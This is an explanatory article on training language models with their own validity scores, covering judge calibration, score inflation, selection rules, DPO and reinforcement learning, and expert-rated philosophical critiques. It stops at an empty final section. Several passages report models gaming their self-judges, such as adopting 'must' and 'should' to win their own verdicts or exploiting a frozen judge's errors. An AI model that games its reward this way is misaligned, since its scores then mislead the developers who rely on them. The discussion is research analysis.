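# Training a language model on its own validity estimates, and how well those estimates match human judgement

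## What does it mean for a model to estimate the validity of its own output?

Developers usually improve a language model by training it on examples that people have written, corrected or rated. In self-training on validity estimates, the model rates its own answers. It produces several answers to a prompt and scores each for validity, and the developer then trains it further on the highest-scoring answers. No person labels the answers, so the result depends on how closely the model's scores match the judgement of a careful reader or an external check, such as a known solution, a program test or a proof checker.

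Suppose a model writes four arguments that a city should make its buses free. The developer then prompts the same model to score each argument's validity from 0 to 9, and it gives them 7, 9, 6 and 8. The developer keeps the second argument, puts it in a training set with the highest-scoring arguments for a few thousand other claims, trains the model on that set, and repeats the process.

The four arguments differ because of sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software picks one at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different text on each run. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further by adjusting its parameters to make the chosen texts more probable. Some developers instead use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more frequent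 and low-scoring ones rarer.

We call each of the four arguments a candidate, the number the model gives it a self-score, and the repeated cycle a self-training loop. A model that scores text is a judge, whether or not it wrote the text.

### What "valid" can mean

The scoring prompt asked for validity, and researchers use that word in at least three ways.

In logic, an argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. The premises do not have to be true. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give the example "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk", which is valid despite its false conclusion. They also give "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers", which is invalid even though its conclusion is true.

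Few arguments about bus fares would pass the logician's test, so people judge them by an informal sense of validity, in which competent readers accept the step from the reasons to the conclusion. People have long disagreed about what makes a reader competent. Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues summarize the main positions in *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*. Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca held that an argument is valid if it persuades its audience, perhaps an ideally rational one. Stephen Toulmin held that the standard depends on the field, so that replication backs a finding in the natural sciences and proof-checking software might back a theorem. For Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, an argument is valid if an opponent in a regulated dialogue has no strategy that undermines it. An argument could easily pass one of these tests and fail another.

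The factual sense is the plainest: a claim is valid if it is true.

Whether an argument is deductively valid, whether its conclusion is true, and whether readers accept it are three separate questions. Most readers accept the argument "The timetable lists a train at 9:10, so a train will leave at 9:10." It is not deductively valid, since operators cancel trains, and on the morning of a cancellation its conclusion is also false. Adding the premise that every listed train runs makes the argument deductively valid, but its conclusion is still false that morning. "A train will leave at 9:10, so a train will leave at 9:10" is also deductively valid, but no reader would accept it as a reason to believe that the train will leave.

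Scoring prompts often blend the senses. One prompt in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) casts the model as an analyst of "the validity and relevance of arguments" and asks for a single confidence, which is to reflect how well the argument supports or refutes a statement and also how correct and truthful the argument is. A middling answer could then mean a relevant argument with a false premise, or a true remark with little bearing on the matter. Other tasks bring narrower definitions. Alshomary and Wachsmuth (2023), in *Conclusion-based Counter-Argument Generation*, require of a valid counter-argument that it be relevant to the topic and oppose the original conclusion, which a counter-argument built on a falsehood can do. (Their system also samples several candidates and keeps the top one, but a separately trained classifier does the ranking, so no self-score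 enters.)

When a prompt asks strictly for deductive validity, the model's answer may still depend partly on whether the conclusion is believable. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) gave models syllogisms whose conclusions were either true or false in the real world. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B recognised every valid syllogism with a true conclusion but only 61% of the valid ones with a false conclusion. The second figure rose to 93% when it reasoned step by step first. The researchers also took the average difference between the model's internal activations when it labelled statements true and when it labelled them false. Adding that difference to the activations while the model judged validity flipped its verdicts. So this model uses some of the same internal processing to judge truth and validity, and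 its validity score partly measures believability. Of the 14 models that Poddar and colleagues tested, 12 were more accurate where logic and belief agreed, with gaps from under 2 points in the best models to 47 in the worst.

### Self-score, human rating and validity

That leaves three quantities to compare: the self-score, the human rating (people's score for the same output) and validity itself, in whichever sense the task intends. Agreement between two of them does not show that either agrees with the third.

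A model's self-scores may agree with human ratings because the model and the people make the same mistake. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that both tend to call an argument valid when its conclusion is believable, regardless of its logic. Agreement between a model and a panel of people on syllogisms could therefore reflect which conclusions sound right rather than which arguments are valid.

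In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), a small Gemma model wrote arguments about moral dilemmas, compared them in pairs, and was rewarded for the winners. On arguments written by people, its preferences matched those of crowd raters well, at least in the two thirds of pairs where it gave a stable verdict. Yet after training, its accuracy at picking the reference moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, a small drop whose confidence interval excludes zero. One possible explanation is that the model agreed less with people about its own arguments, which were the ones being rewarded, but nobody tested this. Another is that the crowd rated how good the arguments were, which may have little to do with whether a moral judgement is right.

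A model's self-scores can also match validity without matching human ratings. In the 2022 experiments, the models were generally more accurate than people on syllogisms, so a model whose scores closely followed logic would fairly often have correctly disagreed with its human raters.

Even where human ratings are a good guide to validity, a model's self-score can be far off. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains critiques of philosophical positions, which experts rated from 0 to 1. One position is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The argument is deductively valid. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports what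 Aunt Dahlia believes, so it doesn't contain an "ought" in the relevant sense. The normative content comes from the second premise, which in effect means that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its insight.

Self-scores can correlate with human ratings, and human ratings with validity, without self-scores correlating with validity. If the first two correlations are *a* and *b*, the third can be as low as *ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)). When *a* and *b* are positive, this lower limit is above zero only if *a*² + *b*² exceeds 1. If both are 0.7, which many researchers would report as good agreement, the limit is −0.02. Self-scores might agree with human ratings but not track validity if people reward both fluency and sound reasoning, while the self-scores reflect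 only fluency.

### Order and level

Two scorers can also agree in one respect and disagree in another. Here are the four bus arguments again, from best to worst, with invented human ratings on the same 0-to-9 scale.

| Argument | Self-score | Human rating | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Fourth | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| First | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Third | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The four arguments form six pairs, and the model orders every pair the same way people do, so ranking agreement is perfect. However, the model's scores are all too high, by an average of 4.25 points, an excess called score inflation.

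The effect of the inflation depends on how the developer uses the scores. If the developer keeps only the highest-scoring of the four arguments (top-of-n selection, with n = 4), the inflation does no harm, because that argument is also the one people rate highest. A rule that keeps every argument scored 7 or above would include one that people rate 2. However, top-of-n selection adds the best of the four to the training set even when all four are bad.

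It would be worse if the model had scored the same four arguments 1, 2, 4 and 6, from the top of the table down. Its average would match the human average, so inflation would be zero, but every pair would be in the wrong order and the loop would train on the worst argument.

Cooper and colleagues measure how well a judge ranks critiques separately from how well its scores match human ratings. The ranking measure compares pairs of critiques of the same position and penalizes a judge for each pair it puts in the wrong order. The penalty is proportional to the gap between the human ratings, so reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 adds only 0.02. The second measure compares the scores themselves, because anyone who wants to know whether a model has produced a very strong critique needs its 0.9 to mean roughly what an expert's 0.9 means. A model's scores often don't match an expert's this closely.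 In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up on the same data, an untrained Qwen model gave an average score of 0.72 to model-written critiques that the human expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Judge models had helped to choose which critiques entered the data, so that figure probably overstates the inflation on ordinary text.

Calibration is a related idea that applies when a score is a probability. A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often outputs are correct, so that, for example, about 80% of the outputs it gives 80% confidence are correct. A calibrated judge can still be useless for selecting among outputs. If 30% of all outputs are correct, a judge that gives every output 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish between candidates.

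Measures that mix calibration with discernment can mislead for the same reason. Cooper and colleagues imagine critiques that people rate either 0 or 1, and a judge that classifies 80% of them correctly. The judge's mean squared error is 0.20 if it answers 0 or 1, but falls to about 0.16 if it makes the same calls using 0.17 and 0.83. On their real data, only a few frontier models had a lower squared error than a constant guess at the average rating, which was a little over 0.3. This result reflects the choice of squared error more than the models' ability, since many of them ranked the critiques much better than chance.

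### Why anyone would train on self-scores

People could judge the output instead, but for some kinds of output this is slow and expensive. Each expert rating in the dataset of Cooper and colleagues takes about 5 to 15 minutes when the texts are short. Emery Cooper alone rated 946 critiques, which would take roughly 80 to 240 hours at that pace, and the dataset is still tiny by the standards of language-model training. A model can score the same critiques in minutes.

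The experts also don't always agree. The raters spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences on a subset of 52 critiques, and settled most of them. In one case they reached close agreement on the strength of a critique while holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct. Three large disagreements remained. Cooper and colleagues call the questions in the dataset conceptual, meaning that they have no accessible ground truth and no accepted method would settle them.

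Some outputs are hard for people to check. A long proof or an unfamiliar philosophical argument may take more expertise than any available rater has, and this problem grows as models improve. The case for self-scoring here assumes that judging is easier than writing, so that a model that produces a good argument one time in four can still pick it out from the other three. Whether this is true for a given model and task has to be tested.

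In *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Ryan Greenblatt (2021) proposed an early version of training a model on its own validity estimates. One copy of a model such as GPT-3 would answer a set of questions, and a second copy, the judge, would assess whether the answers were truthful. The first copy would then be trained, probably by reinforcement learning, to give answers that the judge calls truthful more often. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, had already used a model as a judge, but that model was fine-tuned for the task and used only for evaluation. Greenblatt's judge would have no special training, and his method would need questions but no human labels.

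Greenblatt thought it likely that the model would adapt the style of its answers to look more truthful to itself, and he presumed that the real gain in truthfulness would be small. The later moral-argument experiment of De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues supports the first worry. "Must" and "should" became far more common in the model's answers during training, and the model's own verdicts favoured those words more than any other stylistic feature measured. Greenblatt also wondered whether any improvement would extend beyond the training questions, and proposed comparing a model trained on TruthfulQA questions with one trained on unrelated questions.

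The commenters were a bit more hopeful. One pointed out that reinforcement learning was unnecessary, since the developer could fine-tune the model on the answers that the judge accepted, as in the bus example. Another said that similar experiments had helped, many of them unpublished, but gave no citations. Greenblatt's list of extensions included giving the judge relevant passages from a source such as Wikipedia, so that its verdicts would draw on more than what the model had already learned.

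## How does the loop turn self-scores into training data?

Greenblatt's proposal and the free-bus example follow the same procedure, which needs a model, a way to score text and a set of prompts without answers.

1. Sample *n* candidates from the model for each prompt.
2. Score every candidate.
3. Select some of the candidates by their scores.
4. Train the model to produce the selected texts more often.
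5. Return to step 1 with the trained model.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) fits most earlier self-improvement methods into this pattern, though the methods differ in how they carry out each step.

### Sampling

The candidates must differ for selection to be possible. Developers control how much they vary with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the software always chooses the most probable token, so all four bus arguments would be identical. Higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) sampled 32 solutions per question at a temperature of 0.7. *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) sampled up to 8 at 0.8.

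A larger *n* makes it more likely that at least one candidate is sound. If a model writes a sound argument one time in four, a set of 4 samples has a 68% chance of containing at least one, and a set of 16 has a 99% chance. However, a larger set is also more likely to include a flawed candidate that receives a high score by mistake.

### Scores that ask about validity

The simplest method is to ask the model "Is this argument valid?" and take the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the next token. Some of the probability goes to tokens other than "Yes" and "No", so developers usually divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of the two. If "Yes" has 0.60 and "No" has 0.15, the score is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. Reinforcement Learning Contemplation, described in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision* (Pang, Li and colleagues,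 2026), uses only the model's answer, scored as 1 for "Yes" or 0 for "No", so many candidates get the same score.

A numerical scale gives finer distinctions. The developer prompts the model for a rating from 0 to 9, reads the probability *p*(*z*) of each digit *z*, and takes the average weighted by those probabilities:

self-score = Σ *z* · *p*(*z*), summed over *z* = 0, 1, …, 9

Every rating on this scale is a single digit, which is convenient because some models split "10" into two tokens. Here are invented probabilities for the four bus arguments. For each argument, the most probable digit is the score it received earlier (7, 9, 6 and 8).

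| Argument | *p*(5) | *p*(6) | *p*(7) | *p*(8) | *p*(9) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 7.1 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8.0 |

For the second argument, the sum is 7 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.3 + 9 × 0.5 = 8.3. This expected score is steadier than a single sampled rating. If the developer sampled one rating for each argument, the fourth would beat the second 22% of the time and tie with it another 32%. Song and colleagues sampled only one rating per response to save computation.

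The model can also write out its reasoning before it gives a rating. This takes more computation but lets the model check the steps of an argument first. On maths problems, Song and colleagues found that selecting answers by a verdict written after reasoning always raised accuracy for medium-sized and large models, while selecting by the probability of the label "Correct" sometimes did not.

Written ratings bunch at the top of the scale. On a scale of 1 to 10, the most common rating was 10 for every model whose ratings Song and colleagues plotted, and a rule that selects candidates by rating can't separate two that both have 10. Computing an expected score at the end of the reasoning may not help much, because the text has often settled the number by then. Averaging ratings over several separately sampled pieces of reasoning works better but is slower.

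Lee and Liang divide the question into three checks. The model reads a solution without its question, guesses what the question was, and judges whether the guess matches the original. It then checks the facts and logic, and finally the correctness of the answer. With the same number of candidates and repetitions, training on solutions that passed all three checks raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by an average of 8.4 points on two maths competitions. A single question about correctness led to a gain of 4.9. (The abstract's figure of 16.7 points is the sum of the two competitions' gains.)

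Other developers have the model compare candidates instead of rating them one at a time. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues sampled eight arguments per dilemma, which form 28 pairs, and had the model judge every pair in both orders. If the verdict changed when the arguments swapped places, they counted the pair as a tie. They then estimated a strength for each argument from its wins, losses and ties. Comparison keeps scores from bunching at the top of the scale, but it requires 56 judgements per prompt. The strengths also measure each argument only against the other seven, so the top-ranked argument can still be a bad one.

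Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, met the same difficulty when they listed all the candidates together and asked the model to choose. They added "None of the above" to the list and treated a high probability for that option as a sign that the chosen answer was bad. Without this option, the scores of Google's PaLM-2 model barely separated its truthful answers from its untruthful ones. With it, a truthful answer outscored an untruthful one about 73% of the time.

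### Scores that measure confidence or typicality

Some scores come from the probabilities that the model assigned while it was writing, and no one asks the model to judge anything. The most direct is the likelihood of the whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Developers work with its logarithm:

log *p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ log *p*(token *t* of *y* | prompt *x* and the earlier tokens)

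This sum falls with every added token, so it favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 50-token argument scores −11.2 and a 100-token argument −22.3. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −0.22 for both.

Even after this correction, likelihood still measures how typical the text is of the model's writing. A stock argument for free buses will score well, whether or not it is a good one, because the model often writes such arguments. If the model has learned a common misconception, its most likely answer may well be false.

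Ren and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA. For each score they measured how often a truthful answer outscored an untruthful one, where guessing gives 50%. With PaLM-2, the figures were 40% for likelihood, 50% for likelihood per token and 74% for the probability of "Yes". With GPT-3, however, the probability of "Yes" reached only 48%, so a score that asks about validity doesn't necessarily measure it. (Another model supplied the verdicts on truthfulness. It agrees with people 90 to 95% of the time.)

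In *Confidence as a Reward*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) propose CRew, which averages the probabilities of only the final answer's tokens, given the reasoning before them. If a solution ends in "108" and the model assigned the three digits probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0, the score is 0.9. The probabilities of the reasoning tokens don't count directly, so unusual phrasing there does not in itself lower the score.

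When choosing among 16 of a model's own solutions to each maths problem, CRew picked a correct one 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.4% for the probability of "Yes", 64.0% for a written rating and 55.8% for a score based on the likelihood of the whole text. Confidence in the final answer is therefore useful evidence of correctness here, even though it doesn't judge the reasoning. It would be little use for the bus arguments, which have no final answer separate from the claim the model was prompted to defend.

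Agreement among samples works on the same sort of task. Huang and colleagues sample many solutions, take the most common final answer, and treat the share of solutions that reach it as the model's confidence. In one of their examples, a restaurant bill has a $10 starter, four $20 main courses and a 20% tip. Two sampled solutions give the correct total, $108, and a third omits the starter and gives $96. The majority answer is $108, with a confidence of two thirds.

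On a set of school maths problems, the majority answer was more often right when the majority was larger. This makes sense if correct reasoning leads to the same answer while mistakes lead to many different ones. But if a model makes the same mistake nearly every time, the majority answer will be wrong. *Semantic Voting* (2025) points out that voting also requires answers that software can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. All four bus arguments conclude that buses should be free, so a vote on their conclusions would be unanimous and wouldn't help distinguish between the arguments.

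### Selecting

If four arguments have expected scores of 7.1, 8.3, 5.9 and 8.0, top-of-4 selection keeps the second. A threshold of 8 keeps the second and fourth. A rule that pairs the best with the worst keeps the second and third and records which scored higher.

Top-of-*n* selection keeps one candidate from every prompt, so the training set covers the same topics as the prompts. A threshold can keep four candidates from one prompt and none from another. This drops prompts the model did badly on, which developers often want, but it also skews the training set toward the topics the model scores most generously.

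The developer also has to choose the threshold. Song and colleagues got their best results by requiring a written rating of at least 8 out of 10, but they found this threshold by checking accuracy against known answers, which a developer without an answer key can't do. As a partial solution, they suggest finding the best threshold on a small model and using it for a large one, since most of their models had the same best threshold. They don't expect that threshold to carry over to a different task.

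Lee and Liang use the strictest rule. A solution must pass all three checks, each repeated up to five times, without a single negative verdict. Suppose a sound solution passes each verdict with probability 0.95, a flawed one passes with probability 0.6, and the verdicts are independent. After 15 verdicts, 46% of the sound solutions would survive, compared with about 0.05% of the flawed ones. The filter removes nearly all the flawed solutions but also more than half of the sound ones, which is why Lee and Liang found that strict filtering works best with many candidates per question.

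Real verdicts are not independent. Repetition removes only the errors that vary from one reading to the next, and a model that has misunderstood a theorem may approve the same bad proof all 15 times.

### Training

Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-likelihood of the second bus argument, given the prompt, as if a person had written it as an example answer. The other three arguments have no effect, and neither does the margin by which the second one won. Huang and colleagues kept every solution that reached the majority answer and wrote each one in four formats, with and without worked examples in the prompt and with and without the reasoning in the output, to keep the model from overfitting to one style. A single question could produce up to 128 training examples.

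Preference optimisation also uses the losing candidate. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a prompt *x*, a preferred text *y*⁺ and a rejected text *y*⁻, the model is trained to make this loss small:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a text, and π₀ is the probability from a fixed copy made before training. Each logarithm measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of one text. The function σ(*u*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*u*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A large constant β keeps the model closer to the fixed copy, because a small change then brings the loss near zero.

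In the bus example, *y*⁺ is the second argument and *y*⁻ is the third. Before training, both logarithms are 0, so the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the second argument by 2 and lowers that of the third by 3, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to −log σ(0.1 × 5) = 0.47.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the second argument's log-probability fell by 1 and the third's fell by 6, the loss would also be 0.47, even though the model would be less likely to write the argument it scored highest. Standard DPO also ignores the size of the gap in self-scores. A pair scored 8.3 and 5.9 has the same effect as a pair scored 8.3 and 8.2, so developers often keep only pairs with a large gap.

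Reinforcement learning uses the scores as rewards and compares each one with a baseline. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues use the average score of the other candidates for the same prompt. For the second bus argument, that average is (7.1 + 5.9 + 8.0) / 3 = 7.0, so its advantage (its score minus the baseline) is 8.3 − 7.0 = 1.3. The fourth has an advantage of 0.9, the first −0.3 and the third −1.9. Training makes the second and fourth arguments more probable and the first and third less so, in rough proportion to these numbers. Before this step, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also subtract a penalty for arguments that are longer than their rivals, because judges tend to favour long answers.

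Most developers add a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output probabilities. Song and colleagues write down where this leads if training succeeds completely:

new probability of a text ∝ old probability × e^(self-score / β)

Suppose that the model could write only the four bus arguments and began with a 25% chance of each. With β = 1, the chances become 14% for the first, 47% for the second, 4% for the third and 35% for the fourth. With β = 0.2, the second argument rises to 82% and the fourth falls to 18%, with almost nothing left for the others. (In this formula a small β permits a large change, as it does in DPO.)

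If the judge added two points to every candidate's score, neither the advantages nor these percentages would change, so uniform score inflation is harmless in this kind of training, as it is in top-of-*n* selection. Inflation does harm when it is uneven. For example, a judge that adds two points only to arguments that sound confident will make the model sound more confident.

### Frozen and changing judges

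After the first update, the developer can keep scoring with the original model or switch to the trained one. Pang and colleagues use a frozen copy of the original as the judge, because the rewards might otherwise shift as the model changes. However, a frozen judge never improves, so the model can keep exploiting its mistakes. The trained model may also start to write texts unlike those the developer tested the judge on.

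A judge that changes with the model might improve, but it might also become more lenient. If the average self-score rises from 6 to 8, the increase could come from better arguments or more lenient scoring, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two. Scoring old and new arguments with the same frozen judge would at least rule out the second explanation.

In the moral-argument experiment of De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, the judge changed along with the writer at every step. On 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, the judge reached no stable verdict for 33.5% before training and 47.3% afterwards. On the pairs it could decide both times, its agreement with the human ratings stayed at about 82%. Since their method counts an unstable verdict as a tie, the increase in unstable verdicts gives the writer less to learn from, at least if the judge is equally unsteady on the model's own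 arguments.

Developers can also update the judge only between rounds. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), each round's model scores the candidates for the next round.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) deliberately train the model to judge answers as well as write them. They wanted to address the way models contradict themselves. In September 2023, for example, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. They have the model write an answer and then judge it, keep the cases where the two agree, and fine-tune the model on both the answer and the verdict.

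A judge that calls everything correct agrees with every answer, and training on that agreement would reinforce the tendency. Li and colleagues therefore sometimes ask the model to write a wrong answer, for which the consistent verdict is "False". On other tasks, the judge has to pick between two texts in random order. Average consistency on six tasks rose from 65% to 94% over three rounds, while training on all the output without filtering left it at 63%.

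Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, since a model can write a false answer and then judge it correct. In this case, answer quality and verdict accuracy also improved, by an average of 16% and 6.3% according to the abstract, or 14% and 8.5% according to the introduction. GPT-4 graded the answers for half of the tasks.

### From agreement to confidence

Huang and colleagues' agreement-based loop is the earliest of these. They applied it to PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy on school maths problems rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. Both figures use a majority vote among samples at test time. Later methods kept the vote and changed the training step. ScPO trains with DPO on the most and least popular answers, and TTRL uses the vote as a reward for reinforcement learning.

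Reinforcement Learning Contemplation replaced the vote by asking the model to score its own output, so the loop could also handle summaries and other texts that have no single answer to count. Pang and colleagues tried it on a model with 780 million parameters, much smaller than PaLM. Average accuracy on 12 reasoning tasks rose from 31.2% to 37.1%. Training on majority answers, which had worked on PaLM, lowered it to about 27%. Reinforcement learning with the true answers as rewards reached about 44%, so self-scores produced a little under half the gain that true answers did.

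Pang and colleagues attribute this success to judging being easier than writing, but one of their tests supports this only weakly. They asked models to write a sentence containing several given words and then to judge whether the sentence was correct. The smallest model wrote a correct sentence 27% of the time and judged correctly 42% of the time, but a judge that always answered "No" would have been right 73% of the time.

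Work in 2025 returned to using the model's confidence as a training signal. RLSC, for example, uses confidence as the reward and needs no answer key. Du and colleagues' method, CRew-DPO, does need known answers, which it uses to sort the model's solutions into correct and incorrect. It then builds DPO pairs from the correct and incorrect solutions whose confidence differs most.

Top-of-*n* selection may not pick the best solution to train on, even when every candidate is valid. Du and colleagues took problems with several correct solutions, and trained one copy of a Llama model on the solution with the highest confidence for each problem and another on the solution with the lowest. The copy trained on the low-confidence solutions did significantly better. The researchers suggest that less certain solutions contain more variety for a model to learn from.

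## Before any training, how closely do self-scores match human ratings?

A direct test would have a model write and score several candidates, then have people rate the same candidates without seeing the scores. Most research on model judges instead gives the model texts by people or other models, which measures how well it judges in general. These results are still useful because a model that can't rank other people's arguments probably won't do much better with its own.

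### Expert ratings of philosophical critiques

The critiques of philosophical positions described earlier, including the one about Aunt Dahlia, belong to a dataset called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). For the 2025 version, Cooper and colleagues collected 951 rated critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as decision theory, ethics, AI safety and politics. Models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people supplied 1,458 ratings, and Emery Cooper gave almost two thirds of them.

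Raters give each critique seven numbers from 0 to 1. Centrality is how much the position would weaken if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product is the share of the position that the critique refutes. If half of the position depends on a claim and the critique half refutes it, the product is 0.25. The other numbers cover correctness, clarity, dead weight (text that contributes nothing), focus on a single issue, and overall quality. A critique that makes only true but trivial remarks can score 1 for correctness and near 0 overall.

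One critique of approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is that it still forces them to vote strategically. Four raters scored the critique's strength from 0.55 to 0.94 and its centrality from 0.33 to 0.50, but their overall ratings all fell between 0.27 and 0.35.

Cooper and colleagues measured how far apart two raters were by averaging the absolute differences between their scores, with half the weight on the overall rating. They compared Emery Cooper's first ratings with those of three other experts and of GPT-5, the best model they tested, on the same critiques.

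| Expert | Critiques | Expert's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5 was 28% to 50% further from Cooper than the other experts were, although its confidence interval overlaps with Kastner's. Part of every distance in the table comes from Cooper's own error. On the 52 critiques that the raters discussed at length, Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 away from the group's final average, and GPT-5's were 0.169 away. Cooper's distance fell to 0.077 after a second look, before the discussion.

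The ranking measure, which weights each reversed pair by the gap between its human ratings, gives similar results. Random guessing had an average error of 0.173. Since guessing gets half of the pairs wrong, a judge that reversed every pair would have an error of about 0.346. GPT-5's error was 0.080, so the pairs it reversed accounted for about 23% of the total gap. GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did no better than chance, so a loop that used either to select critiques like these would train on a more or less random sample.

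Extended reasoning before the rating made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4's error from 0.099 to 0.094 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess is that developers train models to reason mainly on maths and code, where answers are easy to check, and that this training doesn't carry over to philosophy.

These errors may overstate how badly models judge ordinary text, because the researchers deliberately added critiques on which the best judges disagreed. They may also understate it, because most of the model-written critiques are weak and the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong, so a judge could do well just by recognising the style. The human raters didn't see who had written each critique, but they could often tell.

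*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset, with 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. A model's score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100 (Epoch AI). Because the human ratings are noisy, the researchers expect even an ideal judge to score only about 85. The best models were still well below that in August 2026.

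Because a correlation ignores the level of the ratings, the leaderboard can't reveal score inflation.

The 2026 version also includes a way to rate new text. If a position already has three rated critiques, the researchers show a judge all three with their expert ratings, then have it rate a new one written by a model. They describe the resulting ratings as fairly accurate. A developer could use the same method on a model's own candidates, but would need some human ratings for every position.

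### A judge before and after training on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tests whether a much smaller model can judge the same critiques using little compute. The researchers used Qwen 3.6-27B and the expected-score method described earlier, which averages the digits 0 to 9, weighted by their probabilities. In a small preliminary test, they compared this method with ratings given after written reasoning. The numbers are ranking errors, so lower is better.

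| Judge | Immediate rating | Rating after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.108 | 0.100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.065 | 0.050 |

Reasoning reduced Opus 4.8's error by almost a quarter and Qwen's by 8%. Anthropic doesn't release token probabilities for Opus 4.8, so the researchers averaged eight ratings on a scale of 0 to 99 instead. The test critiques differed from those in the 2025 ranking, but Opus 4.8 looks considerably better than GPT-5 did a year earlier.

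Qwen was particularly poor at scoring worthless critiques. In one test set, the human expert rated 100 critiques 0.1 or lower, 58 of them written by models and 42 by people. Qwen gave at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written ones (about 17) and 10% of the human-written ones (about 4). These counts are small, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Qwen also overrated the human-written critiques in this group, giving them an average score of 0.62.

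This matters for self-training because the model writes every candidate in the loop. Keeping everything scored 0.9 or above would have let in all 17 of those critiques. Top-of-*n* selection would do better if a sound critique of the same position scored higher.

The researchers then trained Qwen on the expert ratings. They gave it a target probability for every digit, highest at the expert's rating and falling on both sides in a bell curve, so that small errors were penalized less than large ones. If they had trained it only to produce the right expected score, it could have matched a rating in the middle of the scale by putting half of the probability on each end. They repeated the training on five different divisions of the data into training and test critiques.

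The ranking error fell in all five cases. Training closed about half of the gap between Qwen and Opus 4.8, and the trained model often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. It gave none of the 100 worthless critiques a score of 0.9 or more. On one of the five divisions, the researchers also trained for twelve passes through the data instead of three. The error there was 0.111 before training, 0.076 after three passes and 0.053 after twelve, even though the longer run used only 262 critiques. So a few hundred expert ratings can correct much of this judge's error, at least on critiques from the same source.

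The researchers tested Qwen on reworded critiques to check whether it had learned only to mark down anything that sounds like a model, and it kept its advantage over the untrained model. Rewording barely changed Qwen's ratings, even before training, so the exact wording of the model-written critiques probably doesn't explain their inflated scores. Features that survive rewording, such as a confident claim or a tidy structure, still could. The results on Mandarin translations were less clear, because the trained model did worse than the untrained one on two of the five divisions. Longer training may fix this, since the Mandarin error fell from 0.098 to 0.055 on the division with twelve passes.

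People and other models wrote most of the critiques that Qwen rated, so this is evidence about how well Qwen judges critiques in general, not how well it scores its own. The improvement also came from human ratings, which a self-training loop is not supposed to need.

### Everyday arguments

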